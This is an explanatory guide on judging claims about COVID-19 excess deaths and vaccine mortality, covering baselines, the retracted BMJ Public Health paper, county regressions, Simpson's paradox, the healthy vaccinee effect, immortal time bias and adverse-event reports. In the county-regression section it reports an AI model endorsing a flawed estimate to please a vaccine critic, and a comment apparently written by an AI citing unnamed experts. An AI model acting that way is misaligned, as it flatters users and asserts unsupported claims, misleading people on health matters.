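Users who say that deaths stayed high after the first two pandemic years are often right. Kuhbandner and Reitzner's figures for Germany show about 68,000 excess deaths in 2022, twice as many as in 2021, and about 23,000 in 2023. In *Beyond death counts*, Niewiadomski, Wojtasik and Łyszczarz (2026) estimated the excess in 28 European countries at 451,869 in 2020, 562,798 in 2021, 421,595 in 2022 and 103,771 in 2023. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 10.4 million excess deaths worldwide in 2021 and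 still 3.3 million in 2023.

Niewiadomski and colleagues tried to avoid an arbitrary baseline. They fitted trends over every possible run of years ending in 2019, averaged the predictions after removing outliers, and compared four versions of this procedure. The version limited to straight lines and the years 2010–2019 fitted the years before the pandemic best. This comparison favours short periods, because a line fits ten points more easily than eighteen, so it doesn't establish that this version predicts best. For Germany, they estimate 164,382 excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, while Kuhbandner and Reitzner's figures give about 129,000.

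In the same estimates, Bulgaria had about 41,000 excess deaths in 2021 and about 6,700 fewer deaths than expected in 2023. Either mortality displacement or a baseline that was slightly too high would produce that pattern. In Spain, deaths rose again in 2022 and were close to their earlier pattern in 2023, according to *Is Excess Mortality Returning to Pre-Pandemic Levels?*.

Kusunoki, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent excess mortality in post-pandemic Japan*, extended a straight line from 2015–2019 and found an excess approaching 100,000 deaths a year, with little change in 2025. By 2025 the line extended six years past its last data point, in one of the world's oldest populations. They acknowledge that raw counts are a weak basis in such a population. They also cite a more elaborate model, adjusted for season, temperature and influenza, that found the same sequence up to 2023,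 with a small dip in 2020, a reversal in 2021 and a sharp rise in 2022.

*Mortality in Frankfurt am Main, Germany, 2020–2023* notes that there is no agreed standard for the reference period or the age groups, and follows earlier advice to publish several calculations side by side. An assistant can run several calculations in seconds. If the excess appears with an average, a trend and an age-adjusted baseline, the user has found something real, and the assistant should say so before discussing causes.

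### The retracted BMJ Public Health paper

In 2024 Saskia Mostert and three co-authors published a paper in BMJ Public Health that reported more than three million excess deaths in 47 Western countries from 2020 to 2022. According to Scimex's *Despite COVID-19 vaccines and containment, excess deaths have remained high* (2024), 808,392 of those deaths occurred in 2022, and the authors considered it unclear how many of that year's deaths came from the virus and how many from containment measures or vaccination programmes. The Telegraph's headline was "Covid vaccines may have helped fuel rise in excess deaths". Within weeks the journal added an expression of concern, explaining that the research had not established any such link.

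The journal retracted the paper on 11 August 2026. BMJ Group's *On the grounds of misinformation on causes of death* gives the grounds as misinformation about the possible reasons for the excess and the limited amount of original work. The retraction notice, quoted in Full Fact's *Telegraph updates Covid vaccines article following study retraction* (2026), calls the discussion of causes "imbalanced". The Princess Máxima Center in the Netherlands, where three of the authors had worked, investigated two of them and found no fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, but judged their conclusions misleading and selective.

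The authors disagreed with the journal and with one another. Retraction Watch's *BMJ Group retracts paper on COVID-19 vaccines and mortality* reports that Minke Huibers and Gertjan Kaspers asked for the retraction because they feared that others would misinterpret the paper, but rejected the finding of misinformation. Mostert and Marcel Hoogland opposed the retraction. In June, Mostert testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ron Johnson, who had earlier publicised the faulty military figures. She said the authors "did not claim certainty" about causes and called the investigation censorship. She also said that reviewers had told the authors to delete the section on vaccines and containment or support it with more evidence, and that the journal had ignored her offer to add a section on vaccine effectiveness. The journal considered that revision "insufficient", according to the retraction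 notice.

The critics objected mostly to what the paper left out. In CIDRAP's *Misleading BMJ Public Health paper on COVID-19 excess mortality*, the epidemiologist Simonsen and the modeller Pedersen argued that the paper misquoted a review on autoimmune disease and neglected evidence that vaccines prevented about 90% of severe outcomes. They also objected that it cited a global infection fatality rate of 0.23%, when an estimate for ageing Western populations was about 0.8%. They thought COVID-19 itself was by far the most likely cause of the excess deaths, and cited a calculation that it directly explained 85% of those in the United States. That figure leaves 15% for everything else, and it cannot show what caused the excess in any particular country in 2022.

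The economist Ariel Karlinsky and a colleague did the work behind the excess estimates, and Karlinsky believes that Mostert's team copied their text. As evidence he pointed to his phrase "compromise between flexibility and simplicity", which resembles the retracted paper's "a trade-off between suppleness and chasteness". He also told Retraction Watch that the journal had rejected his critical commentary without review in 2024.

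The journal gave two grounds for the retraction, and neither was that the deaths didn't happen. Karlinsky, who repeatedly asked for the retraction, helped to calculate the estimates, and Niewiadomski and colleagues found a large excess in 2022 using their own baseline. If a user cites the paper for the count, the assistant should point to those other sources and mention the retraction. If the user cites it as evidence that vaccines killed people, replying that the paper never tested any cause is more useful than saying it was retracted for misinformation, because a user who distrusts journals has no reason to be persuaded by a journal's decision.

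### Why "deaths rose after the rollout" proves little

Msemburi and colleagues estimated 4.47 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 10.36 million in 2021, so the excess more than doubled in the year most countries began vaccinating. They attribute the sharp rise in mid-2021 almost entirely to India's wave of infection. More dangerous variants spread that year, and in many places infections grew faster than vaccination. Governments lifted restrictions, and patients who had missed appointments in 2020 turned up with advanced disease. All of this happened after the rollout began, and a national chart of deaths is not enough to separate the effects of these changes.

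Timing can rule out a cause. Vaccines did not cause the excess deaths of spring 2020, because nobody outside a trial had received one. Timing can also provide a better test when a programme reaches different groups in different months. If a vaccine were causing the excess, deaths should rise first among the people who got it first, then among the next group. But health services often time campaigns to coincide with a wave of infection, which would produce some of the same pattern.

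The usual baseline, a trend from 2015 to 2019, also doesn't match claims about the vaccine, because it predicts deaths with neither the pandemic nor the vaccine. To measure the vaccine's effect, the analyst needs the number of deaths expected with the pandemic but without the vaccine, which can't be estimated from a pre-pandemic trend. This problem affects claims of benefit as much as claims of harm. If excess deaths fall after a booster campaign, the decline might be due to the boosters, immunity from infection or mortality displacement.

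### From counties to people

Comparing regions over the same years appears to avoid this problem. Aarstad, of Western Norway University of Applied Sciences, compared more than 3,000 American counties and claimed that the COVID-19 vaccine had caused 138,229 deaths in 2022 and 150,602 in 2023, almost 290,000 in total. In the version published in February 2026, then awaiting peer review, the figures rose to 176,031 and 167,566.

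The calculation has three steps, as set out by Aarstad, in *Why COVID-19 vaccination cannot be ruled out as an explanation*:

1. Divide each county's death rate in 2022 by its rate in 2018–2019 and multiply by 100. An average county scored 113.8.
2. Fit a regression of this score on the number of doses per 100 residents at the end of 2021, with the county's scores for 2020 and 2021 as controls. Each extra dose per 100 went with a score 0.042 higher.
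3. Predict the score for a county with no doses instead of the average 144.3. The result is 107.7, and the gap between 113.8 and 107.7, applied to all American deaths, gives 176,031.

The third step turns a pattern among counties into a number of people whom the vaccine killed. This is the ecological fallacy: inferring how individuals fare from the averages of the groups they belong to. Two invented counties of 100,000 people show how badly it can mislead:

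| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated residents | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Deaths per year before the pandemic | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths in 2022 | 1,100 | 1,040 |
| Deaths among the vaccinated | 800 (1.0%) | 320 (0.8%) |
| Deaths among the unvaccinated | 300 (1.5%) | 720 (1.2%) |

The county with more vaccination had the larger rise in deaths, yet in both counties vaccinated people died at two-thirds the rate of unvaccinated people. County A might simply have aged faster. (The lower rate among the vaccinated doesn't prove protection either, because the two groups may differ in health.)

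Aarstad did not adjust for age. A reader posted an objection, apparently written by an AI model, that older counties have both more vaccination and more deaths. That isn't quite right, because the score compares each county with its own past. Age is a problem if highly vaccinated counties were ageing faster than the others. In the same comment, the reader claimed that "independent demographers" had rerun the data and seen the effect vanish, but named none of them. The reader also objected that Aarstad's statistical model leaves half the variation unexplained, which by itself doesn't make the vaccine estimate wrong.

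Controlling for 2021 deaths causes a subtler problem. Vaccination went on throughout that year, so a county's 2021 score may already reflect it. If a highly vaccinated county and a less vaccinated one have equal 2021 scores, and the vaccine saved lives that year, the first county must have had some other disadvantage. That disadvantage may persist into 2022, and the regression will then attribute its effect to the vaccine. Mortality displacement can have a similar effect if less vaccinated counties lost more frail people in 2021 and so had fewer deaths the next year.

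*It is unlikely that COVID-19 vaccination reduced US mortality in 2021*, by Aarstad, contains the most telling evidence against the method. A similar county regression for 2021 had the opposite result, with average uptake by the end of March associated with 6.34% lower mortality than zero uptake. Aarstad did not credit the vaccine, because uptake at the end of 2020, when only about 1% of people had had a dose, was also associated with 8.59% lower mortality. This was a sensible check, although only 34 counties had the data for it. So few doses are unlikely to have prevented one death in twelve, so the method is probably picking up other differences between counties, and it could do the same in 2022. Aarstad called the 2021 result "a correlation, not a causal relationship" but described the 2022 result as a count of deaths.

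*Is There a Link between the 2021 COVID-19 Vaccination Uptake in Europe*, Aarstad and Kvitastein's earlier paper on European countries, singles out the ecological fallacy as an issue for its own findings. The county paper names one limitation, that it doesn't distinguish between types of vaccine.

An AI model also endorsed the claim when the vaccine critic Steve Kirsch asked it about the original figures, and Aarstad reproduced its answer in *Jarle Aarstad's study is "one of the strongest population-level pieces of evidence*. The model praised the tight confidence intervals and dismissed concerns about older populations on the grounds that the controls for earlier mortality had dealt with them. The intervals are tight because there are 3,000 counties, but adding counties would not correct for a difference between them that the regression omits.

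Regional studies that favour vaccines deserve the same treatment. Barro (2022), in *Vaccination Rates and COVID Outcomes across U.S. States*, found that states with more vaccination had fewer deaths up to December 2021, but warned of omitted variables and reverse causation. Science Feedback (2023) criticised a claim based on handpicked countries, partly by citing an opposite correlation between countries over a longer period. Kusunoki and colleagues report that the correlation between doses and excess deaths across regions of Japan was −0.36 early in the pandemic and +0.55 later. Kuhbandner and Reitzner found a positive correlation across the 16 German states in the third pandemic year, but cautioned that it was not necessarily causal. An assistant can accept any of these correlations as a reason to look further, but the user needs records of each person's doses, their dates, and whether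 the person died to learn whether vaccinated people died more often.

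## Comparing death rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people

Some users have a record of each person's doses and date of death, which Aarstad's county comparison lacked. In 2024 the Czech health statistics institute published a file with one row for each of 11 million residents. Vencalek, Furst and colleagues (2025) write in *The Mirror of Erised* that they know of no other official file of this kind that covers a whole country. Anyone can download it and calculate death rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but it is much harder to tell whether the vaccine caused any of the difference.

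### How age can reverse the result

Suppose a country has a million old adults and a million young ones, and a user counts the deaths in one year:

| Group | People | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, vaccinated | 900,000 | 36,000 | 4.0% |
| Old, unvaccinated | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| Young, vaccinated | 500,000 | 500 | 0.10% |
| Young, unvaccinated | 500,000 | 600 | 0.12% |
| All vaccinated | 1,400,000 | 36,500 | 2.61% |
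| All unvaccinated | 600,000 | 5,600 | 0.93% |

Overall, vaccinated people died at 2.8 times the rate of unvaccinated people. But within each age group they died at a lower rate, 0.80 times the unvaccinated rate among the old and 0.83 times among the young. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because old people die about 40 times as often as young people and make up 64% of the vaccinated but only 17% of the unvaccinated.

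Raw death counts are an even worse basis for comparison. In reply to a freedom of information request, ONS (2023) listed 89,060 deaths among people aged 60 to 69 who had had at least one vaccine dose and 10,501 among the unvaccinated. It warned that such counts are not a useful guide to risk because they ignore the size of each group.

ONS had published a real case of the paradox in November 2021. Its dataset treated everyone aged 10 to 59 as one group, in which vaccinated people had the higher death rate. Older and more vulnerable people in that group were both more likely to have had the vaccine and more likely to die. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) criticised ONS for not doing more to prevent misreading in a letter titled *Deaths involving COVID-19 by vaccination status publication*. ONS added a footnote, and Emma Rourke of ONS, in a reply with the same title, promised to break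 the age band down further.

The regulator also complained about an error that made the vaccine look more effective than it was. ONS had led with a single comparison of COVID-19 death rates for January to September 2021, a period in which the share of people with two doses rose from 0.8% to 77.4%. Most of the time people spent unvaccinated therefore fell in the winter wave, and most of the time they spent vaccinated fell in the summer. Suppose the vaccine does nothing, and 50 in every 100,000 people die in January, when 1% of the population is vaccinated, but only 5 in every 100,000 die in July, when 80% is. Combining the two months gives 42 deaths per 100,000 for the unvaccinated and 6 for the vaccinated, so the vaccine appears to prevent 87% of deaths. The comparison has to be between people of the same age in the same calendar month.

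Even a fair comparison within each age group doesn't prove that the vaccine helped. In the table, old vaccinated people died at 0.80 times the rate of old unvaccinated people. Suppose again that the vaccine does nothing, and that about 1,040 of the 100,000 old unvaccinated people weren't given a dose because they were already dying when it arrived. If everyone else in the group dies at the ordinary 4%, the total is about 5,000 deaths, which matches the table. Those 1,040 people, about one in a thousand of all old people, vaccinated and unvaccinated, are enough to produce the whole apparent benefit.

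### The healthy vaccinee effect

Vaccinated people often have lower death rates because people close to death are less likely to get a dose, which is called the healthy vaccinee effect. Doctors don't usually vaccinate a patient in the last days of life, people with a fever postpone their appointments, and frail people may not be able to reach a clinic. Some researchers also use the term for a more lasting difference, that people who accept vaccines tend to look after their health.

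An opposite bias, the indication effect, arises when a health service offers the vaccine first to people who are already ill. Both biases can occur in the same campaign, so an assistant can't assume which way the comparison is biased.

Part of the healthy vaccinee effect fades over time. Someone well enough to attend an appointment in March may be terminally ill by September, and many people who were dying in March and missed the vaccine will have died by then. *Assessing healthy vaccinee effect in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies* (Chemaitelly, Ayoub and colleagues, 2025) reports on this change in Qatar. The researchers matched 812,583 people who had received two doses with unvaccinated people of the same sex, age group, nationality, medical conditions and infection history, then compared deaths from causes other than COVID-19. In the first six months, vaccinated people died from these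 causes at 0.35 times the rate of unvaccinated people (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.46). After that, the ratio was 1.52 (1.19 to 1.94).

A user who saw only the second figure, 1.52, could claim that the vaccine raises mortality by half. But over the full 990 days, the cumulative risk of a non-COVID death was almost identical, at 0.070% for the vaccinated and 0.071% for the unvaccinated. Follow-up of a pair also ended if the unvaccinated partner got a dose, so the later comparison covers a selected group of pairs, and many of the sickest unvaccinated people were already gone by then. Late harm from the vaccine could also explain the 1.52, and this study alone can't rule it out.

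The fading can also mislead because it makes death rates rise with time since the dose, even if the vaccine is harmless. According to *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design*, the British death rate in 2021 was 795 per 100,000 in the first three weeks after a first dose and 1,232 afterwards. Fürst, Bazalová and colleagues (2024), in *Does the healthy vaccinee bias rule them all?*, found a steeper rise in the records of two Czech insurers. A chart of either rise looks like evidence of delayed poisoning to someone who already expects it.

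### What the Czech records show

The effect is easiest to see in deaths that the vaccine could not have prevented. Vencalek and colleagues used the national file to calculate monthly death rates for 5.6 million people. In April and May 2021, people born in the 1940s who had received two doses died at less than a fifth of the rate of unvaccinated people of the same age. Even a perfect COVID-19 vaccine could not have cut total deaths that much. The gap remained from June to September, when fewer than 100 of about 35,000 deaths in the country involved COVID-19.

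In the same file, people with exactly one dose died at a higher rate than the unvaccinated, both at the start of 2021 and from that summer onwards, which looks like evidence of harm. Vencalek and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the first period to the indication effect, since care-home residents and the chronically ill received the earliest doses. By the summer, most healthy people had received a second dose, so people too ill to return made up more of the one-dose group.

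Boosters moved people between groups in the same way. In December 2021, men born in the 1940s who had had a booster died at 20% of the rate of men with only two doses. The two-dose group's death rate rose as its healthier members got boosters, and by early 2022 it matched that of the unvaccinated. A user who plots only the two-dose group would see this rise.

Šmíd, Tuček and colleagues (2024) dispute this reading in *No evidence of a "healthy vaccinee effect" in COVID-19 vaccination data*, a letter responding to the earlier insurance study. They examined 2.9 million Czechs aged 60 or over and found that the vaccinated had more recorded illnesses. They called this irrefutable evidence against the effect and suggested that the vaccine might instead have prevented deaths from long COVID.

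The finding about illnesses is compatible with a healthy vaccinee effect. A list of diagnoses partly measures how often someone sees a doctor, and a man with well-controlled diabetes has a diagnosis but isn't dying. The long COVID explanation has a bigger problem, which is that total deaths in the summer of 2021 matched the number expected from 2019 death rates. They should have been well above it if long COVID had been killing unvaccinated people in such numbers. Mortality displacement after the winter wave may have lowered the number of deaths to expect, which would weaken this argument. But long COVID would still have to explain a gap of up to fivefold in a group that mostly got its doses as the wave was ending.

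Jedlička (2024), in *Failure to address crucial biases other than the healthy vaccinee effect*, accepted that this effect was real but thought the insurance study had missed two other biases, the indication effect and the clinical practice of not vaccinating patients at imminent risk of death. The dispute is partly about terminology, since many researchers count the second bias as part of the healthy vaccinee effect.

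Records from elsewhere fit the Czech pattern. In the Japanese city of Hamamatsu, only 52 of 8,823 deaths in 2021 were from COVID-19, yet *Age-specific patterns of all-cause mortality across COVID-19 booster dose groups* reports a large gap in total mortality between people with two doses and people with none. The pattern has continued with newer vaccines. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* reports that during 2024–2025, the death rate from all causes among elderly people who had received that season's dose was less than half the rate among those who had not.

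### Deaths in the wrong group

Each death has to be counted in the same group in which the person who died was counted. Suppose 200,000 people have just had a vaccine that has no effect, and 300,000 have not. In one week, 20 people die in the first group and 30 in the second, so both groups have a death rate of 1.0 per 10,000.

An analyst then counts people as vaccinated only from two weeks after the dose, and adds the 20 deaths to the unvaccinated total without moving the 200,000 people. The unvaccinated rate becomes 50 / 300,000, or 1.67 per 10,000, and the newly vaccinated appear to have no deaths. Moving the people along with the deaths gives 50 / 500,000, which is 1.0 per 10,000 again.

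Whether a waiting period is appropriate depends on the question. In *COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness Against Mortality in the Omicron Period*, a study of deaths in Indiana, Farzana, Rossi and colleagues (2025) treated people as vaccinated only from 30 days after each dose, to give the vaccine time to work and to reduce the healthy vaccinee effect. That is reasonable for measuring how well a vaccine protects, but a user who suspects that it kills people within days needs to count deaths from the day of the dose.

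A related mistake is harder to spot. Imagine 200,000 unvaccinated people, of whom 20 die in a week, spread evenly. Half of the 200,000 have an appointment for the inert vaccine in the middle of the week. Ten people die before then, including five who had appointments, and all ten die unvaccinated. Of the ten who die afterwards, five have had the vaccine. An analyst who sorts the survivors by their status on Sunday gets:

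- 5 deaths among about 100,000 vaccinated people
- 15 deaths among about 100,000 unvaccinated people

The inert vaccine appears to cut deaths by two-thirds. People had to survive until their appointment to be counted as vaccinated, so the analyst has credited the vaccinated group with half a week in which none of its members could die. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. The analyst can remove this bias by counting time instead of people, adding each person's time to the unvaccinated total until the dose and to the vaccinated total after it. The unvaccinated then have 15 deaths in 150,000 person-weeks and the vaccinated have 5 in 50,000, so both groups have a death rate of 1.0 per 10,000 person-weeks.

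Early ONS releases used the rule in this example, recording a person's vaccination status as of the date of death, or as of the last day of the week for those who survived. This rule matters only in weeks when many people get a dose, and later releases used person-years instead. Users tend to make the mistake on a larger scale, by comparing everyone who had a dose at any time in 2021 with everyone who never did, and counting deaths from 1 January.

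### The English figures and their critics

One of the main criticisms of ONS was that it recorded many people who died soon after a dose as unvaccinated, and missed other deaths in the first two weeks altogether. Fenton, Neil and colleagues made this criticism to OSR in *The ONS data on vaccine mortality is not fit for purpose*. They also argued that ONS had grossly underestimated how many people were unvaccinated, and asked it to withdraw the dataset.

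In January 2023, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) accepted part of this criticism in *ONS Deaths by Vaccination Status statistics*. The dataset covered only people who had answered the 2011 census and were registered with a family doctor, about 79% of the population. The people left out were probably younger and less likely to be vaccinated. OSR replied that ONS used the group sizes only to calculate death rates, not to measure uptake. This is a partial defence. Leaving out unvaccinated people doesn't distort their death rate if ONS leaves out their deaths too, unless the missing people die at a different rate from the rest.

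OSR found no evidence that deaths were systematically undercounted, and thought the healthy vaccinee effect was a likely explanation for the low death rate in the first three weeks after vaccination. ONS had confirmed that it counted people who died soon after a dose as vaccinated.

ONS's final release, *Deaths involving COVID-19 by vaccination status, England* (2023), indicates the size of the problem. Switching to the 2021 census raised coverage to 91.6%. ONS also added 1,484 vaccinations that clinics had entered only after the person died. An analyst whose file lacks these entries would count those people as unvaccinated. With just over a million deaths in total, this would hardly change the rates for whole years, but it could matter a great deal for the first few days after a dose. ONS also removed 103,142 people with inconsistent dose records, and acknowledged that this would raise the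 death rate for people with one dose.

Where Are the Numbers' *The latest ONS data on deaths by covid vaccination status* (2023) argued that higher non-COVID mortality among the unvaccinated confirmed that ONS had still not removed the bias. This was correct, and ONS itself stated that underlying health might differ between the groups and that its rates did not measure vaccine effectiveness. OSR also ruled out using the rates to judge vaccine safety.

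This doesn't mean the regulator doubted the vaccine. *OSR statement on use of vaccination statistics* stressed that the regulator's reply had directed readers to UK Health Security Agency surveillance reports, which covered effectiveness against hospitalisation and death. If a user quotes the reply as an official admission that the vaccines failed, the assistant should supply that context. It should object just as readily when someone cites the ONS rates as proof that the vaccines worked.

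### The leaked New Zealand records

In a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 30 November 2023, Steve Kirsch claimed that records from New Zealand proved that COVID-19 vaccines had killed about one person per 1,000 doses, or 13 million people worldwide. Barry Young, a database administrator at the country's health agency, had given him the records without authorisation. Police arrested Young, and the agency obtained an injunction against publication. Kirsch later devised a method called KCOR for comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

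The file covered about 4 million of the 12 million doses given in New Zealand. FactCheck.org's *Flawed Analysis of New Zealand Data Doesn’t Show COVID-19 Vaccines Killed Millions* explains that these doses came from a pay-per-dose scheme, which apparently reimbursed providers such as family doctors and was separate from mass vaccination clinics. Kirsch said that doses were included more or less at random but offered no evidence. He also acknowledged that many people's records were incomplete, so the file might include someone's third dose but not their first two.

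The file contained no unvaccinated people, so Kirsch compared the vaccinated with themselves. He assumed that the healthy vaccinee effect ends three weeks after a dose, took the death rate at that point as the baseline, and attributed every death above it to the vaccine. The biostatistician Jeffrey Morris told FactCheck.org that nothing supports that cut-off. In Qatar, Chemaitelly and colleagues found that the vaccinated still had a much lower death rate than the unvaccinated when averaged over the first six months. Suppose that old people normally die at a rate of 40 per 1,000 a year, and that three weeks after an inert vaccine the rate is still only 30 because people who were already dying didn't get vaccinated. As the rate returns to 40, Kirsch's method would attribute up to 10 deaths per 1,000 a year to the vaccine.

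The timing of doses causes a similar problem. Deaths rise every winter, so they also rise in the months after an autumn dose. New Zealand also relaxed its restrictions after most people had been vaccinated, and waves of COVID-19 followed in March and August 2022. According to Science Feedback's *Steve Kirsch’s claim that New Zealand data shows COVID-19 vaccines killed millions*, deaths after vaccination rose only among older people, a pattern hidden in Kirsch's chart because it combined all ages.

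Fact-checks also need to be checked. Science Feedback says the healthy vaccinee effect occurs because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, but that is the indication effect, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Its main argument is that New Zealand had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2021, when over 90% of adults got vaccinated, but restrictions were suppressing deaths that year. It quotes 439 fewer deaths per million than normal in 2020, before the vaccine, and only 8 fewer in 2021. A user could fairly point out that mortality rose by about 430 per million in the year of the rollout.

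Even if the vaccine caused the entire rise in deaths, Kirsch's estimate of one death per 1,000 doses would still be several times too high. In a country of roughly 5 million people, that rise amounts to about 2,200 deaths. Nearly 4 million New Zealanders have had two doses, most of them by early 2022, so Kirsch's rate implies about 8,000 deaths. An assistant can do this calculation without opening the leaked file, which contains dates of birth, vaccination and death that could identify individuals.

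### Making the groups comparable

The simplest remedy for the age problem is to compare age-standardised rates, using the same mix of ages for both groups:

standardised rate = Σ (standard population at each age × death rate at that age) / Σ standard population

In the first example, using the whole country as the standard gives death rates of (1,000,000 × 4.0% + 1,000,000 × 0.10%) / 2,000,000 = 2.05% for the vaccinated and 2.56% for the unvaccinated. The vaccinated-to-unvaccinated ratio falls from 2.8 to 0.80. But standardisation corrects only for the variables the analyst includes, and wide age bands leave some of the age difference uncorrected.

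Matching, as in the Qatar study, can account for several characteristics at once, but only recorded ones. Two 80-year-olds with heart failure look the same in a file even if one plays tennis and the other can't get out of bed. Chemaitelly and colleagues cite a study in which elderly people who couldn't bathe without help were 13 times as likely to die and 52% less likely to get vaccinated. Matching also discards everyone without a match. Only 1,983 of the 812,583 vaccinated people in the matched sample were aged 70 or over, so the result barely applies to the ages at which most people die.

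A more ambitious approach is to emulate a trial. The analyst describes the randomised experiment that would answer the question, then applies its rules to the records as closely as possible. The most useful rule concerns time zero, which *Timescales in Time-to-Event Analyses in Pregnancy* (Latour, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2026) defines as the point at which researchers apply the eligibility criteria, assign treatment and begin follow-up. If the analyst has to look past that point to find out who got the treatment, the analysis will include immortal time.

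Semenzato, Le Vu and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination and 4-Year All-Cause Mortality Among Adults*, applied this approach to 28.7 million people in France aged 18 to 59. Their unvaccinated group included only people who were alive and still unvaccinated on 1 November 2021. To avoid immortal time in that group, they assigned each member a random start date matching the pattern of real vaccinations, then started counting deaths six months later in both groups. They also weighted the vaccinated to resemble the unvaccinated in age, region, deprivation and dozens of medical conditions. Over nearly four years, the vaccinated died at 0.75 times the rate of the unvaccinated.

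The design excluded people vaccinated before May 2021, many of whom had priority because of their health. In *Healthy vaccinee effect by study design*, Günther, Walach and colleagues (2026) argue that this exclusion created the apparent benefit. They estimate that the excluded people died at twice the national rate for that age range. Including them raises the annual death rate of the vaccinated to 1.72 per 1,000, about the same as the 1.69 for the unvaccinated.

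Criticizing the exclusion is fair, but 1.72 and 1.69 are crude rates and the excluded people were older, so comparing them repeats the mistake in this section's first table. Günther and colleagues list national death rates by age, which allow a rough correction. At those rates, one would expect about 1.77 deaths per 1,000 among all the vaccinated and 1.46 among the unvaccinated. The actual rate is 3% below the expected rate for the vaccinated and 16% above it for the unvaccinated, so the age-adjusted ratio of vaccinated to unvaccinated death rates is about 0.84. The exclusion may explain part of the French result, but age explains much of what Günther and colleagues attribute to the exclusion.

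### Negative controls

None of these methods can remove a difference that nobody recorded, but an analyst can look for signs of one with a negative control, like the unrelated codes in the military database. If vaccinated people also have fewer events that the vaccine can't plausibly affect, the groups were different to begin with.

In the French study, vaccinated people were 26% less likely to die in transport crashes and 27% less likely to drown, even after weighting. Those differences are close to the 25% difference in deaths from all causes. Semenzato and colleagues used hospital admissions for injuries to adjust their main estimate, which moved from 0.75 to between 0.80 and 0.83. They concluded that the vaccine was highly unlikely to have increased deaths in the long term, and acknowledged that some confounding probably remained. The study is good evidence against the claim that the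 vaccine killed large numbers of young adults, but it gives little support to the claim that the vaccine prevented a fifth of their deaths.

Farzana and colleagues controlled for differences in health by dividing each group's COVID-19 deaths by its deaths from other natural causes, since a healthier group would have fewer of both. Among people aged 60 and over, the vaccinated had about 0.3 times the non-COVID death rate of the unvaccinated. Dividing the raw COVID-19 death ratio by 0.3 removes the bias from this difference. For example, a raw ratio of 0.15, an apparent 85% reduction in deaths, becomes 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, or a 50% reduction.

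This method assumes that the vaccine has no effect on other natural deaths, so a user can't use it to investigate whether the vaccine causes such deaths. If the vaccine caused fatal heart attacks, for example, those deaths would enlarge the denominator for the vaccinated and make the vaccine look more protective.

A quiet period can also serve as the control. Pálinkás and Sándor (2022), in *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination in Preventing All-Cause Mortality among Adults*, measured the gap in Hungarian death rates during the summer lull of 2021 and used it to correct the gap during the preceding wave. Since the healthy vaccinee effect fades, a correction taken from later months may be too small. *Debiasing hazard-based, time-varying vaccine effects using vaccine-irrelevant infections* (2025) proposes using infections that the vaccine can't prevent as the control. In simulations, this method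 had little bias where a standard model was badly wrong.

When used as a control, crash deaths reveal differences in risk-taking and perhaps in wealth, but may miss the difference between a healthy person and one with weeks to live. Cancer deaths would be more sensitive to that difference, but a user who believes the vaccine causes cancer won't accept them as a control. It helps if the assistant and the user agree on the control before looking at the result.

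### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

When no good control is available, the E-value gives a rough idea of how fragile a result is. It is the smallest association that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond everything the analyst has already adjusted for, to explain the result away. For a rate ratio RR above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

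If a user finds that vaccinated people died at 1.24 times the rate of unvaccinated people, the E-value is 1.24 + √(1.24 × 0.24) = 1.79. This means a hidden trait could account for the whole difference if it were 1.79 times as common among the vaccinated and multiplied the risk of death by 1.79. Chronic illness could be such a trait if the campaign vaccinated chronically ill people first.

To calculate the E-value for a ratio below 1, the analyst first divides 1 by the ratio. The old people's ratio of 0.80 becomes 1.25, which gives an E-value of 1.81. Needing help to bathe is associated with both death and vaccination more strongly than that, so it could explain the apparent benefit if it were common enough. Semenzato and colleagues reported an E-value of 1.99 for their main result.

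No particular E-value makes a finding safe. An E-value is useful only when compared with an actual candidate confounder, and several weak confounders can together bias a result as much as a strong one. It also doesn't account for counting errors. If people vaccinated months earlier die at 1.0 per 10,000 and the misplaced deaths raise the unvaccinated rate to 1.67, the E-value is about 2.7. The finding then looks robust even though the entire difference comes from counting 20 deaths in the wrong group.

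## Adverse-event reports and background rates

People without access to individual records often turn to adverse-event reports, which anyone can download in the United States. Johnson (2026) wrote to the health secretary in May that the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) listed 39,077 deaths worldwide after COVID-19 vaccination, 9,329 of them within two days of a dose. Johnson thought the raw numbers should have been enough to raise the alarm. But these are counts of reports, and the vaccines could have killed far fewer people or, in principle, more.

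### Who files a report and who checks it

Lareb, the Dutch centre for drug safety, accepts reports from patients and health professionals based on suspicion alone, much as VAERS and Britain's Yellow Card scheme do.

Johnson released the letter with a review by staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which runs VAERS with the CDC. According to the review, after someone reports a death, a contractor asks the reporter or the doctor for vaccination records, the death certificate and any autopsy report. FDA medical officers then read each death report for COVID-19 vaccines, but they don't usually decide whether the vaccine caused the death. A user is therefore wrong to say either that nobody checks the reports or that officials have confirmed them.

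The number of reports depends heavily on rules and habits. Reporting to VAERS is generally voluntary, but the emergency authorisations for COVID-19 vaccines required providers to report every death after a dose, whatever they thought had caused it. Differences between the number of death reports for COVID-19 and flu vaccines therefore partly reflect different reporting rules. Publicity can also increase reporting. If newspapers cover heart inflammation in June, doctors may file reports about patients they saw in March, which would raise the number of reports that month even if there were no new cases.

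Reporting habits also differ between countries. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *If the data were not [correct], whose fault is this?* (2021) quoted 701 reports per 100,000 vaccinations in the Netherlands, 15 in Poland and a European average of 127. The vaccines were much the same, so most of the 47-fold difference between the Netherlands and Poland must come from reporting.

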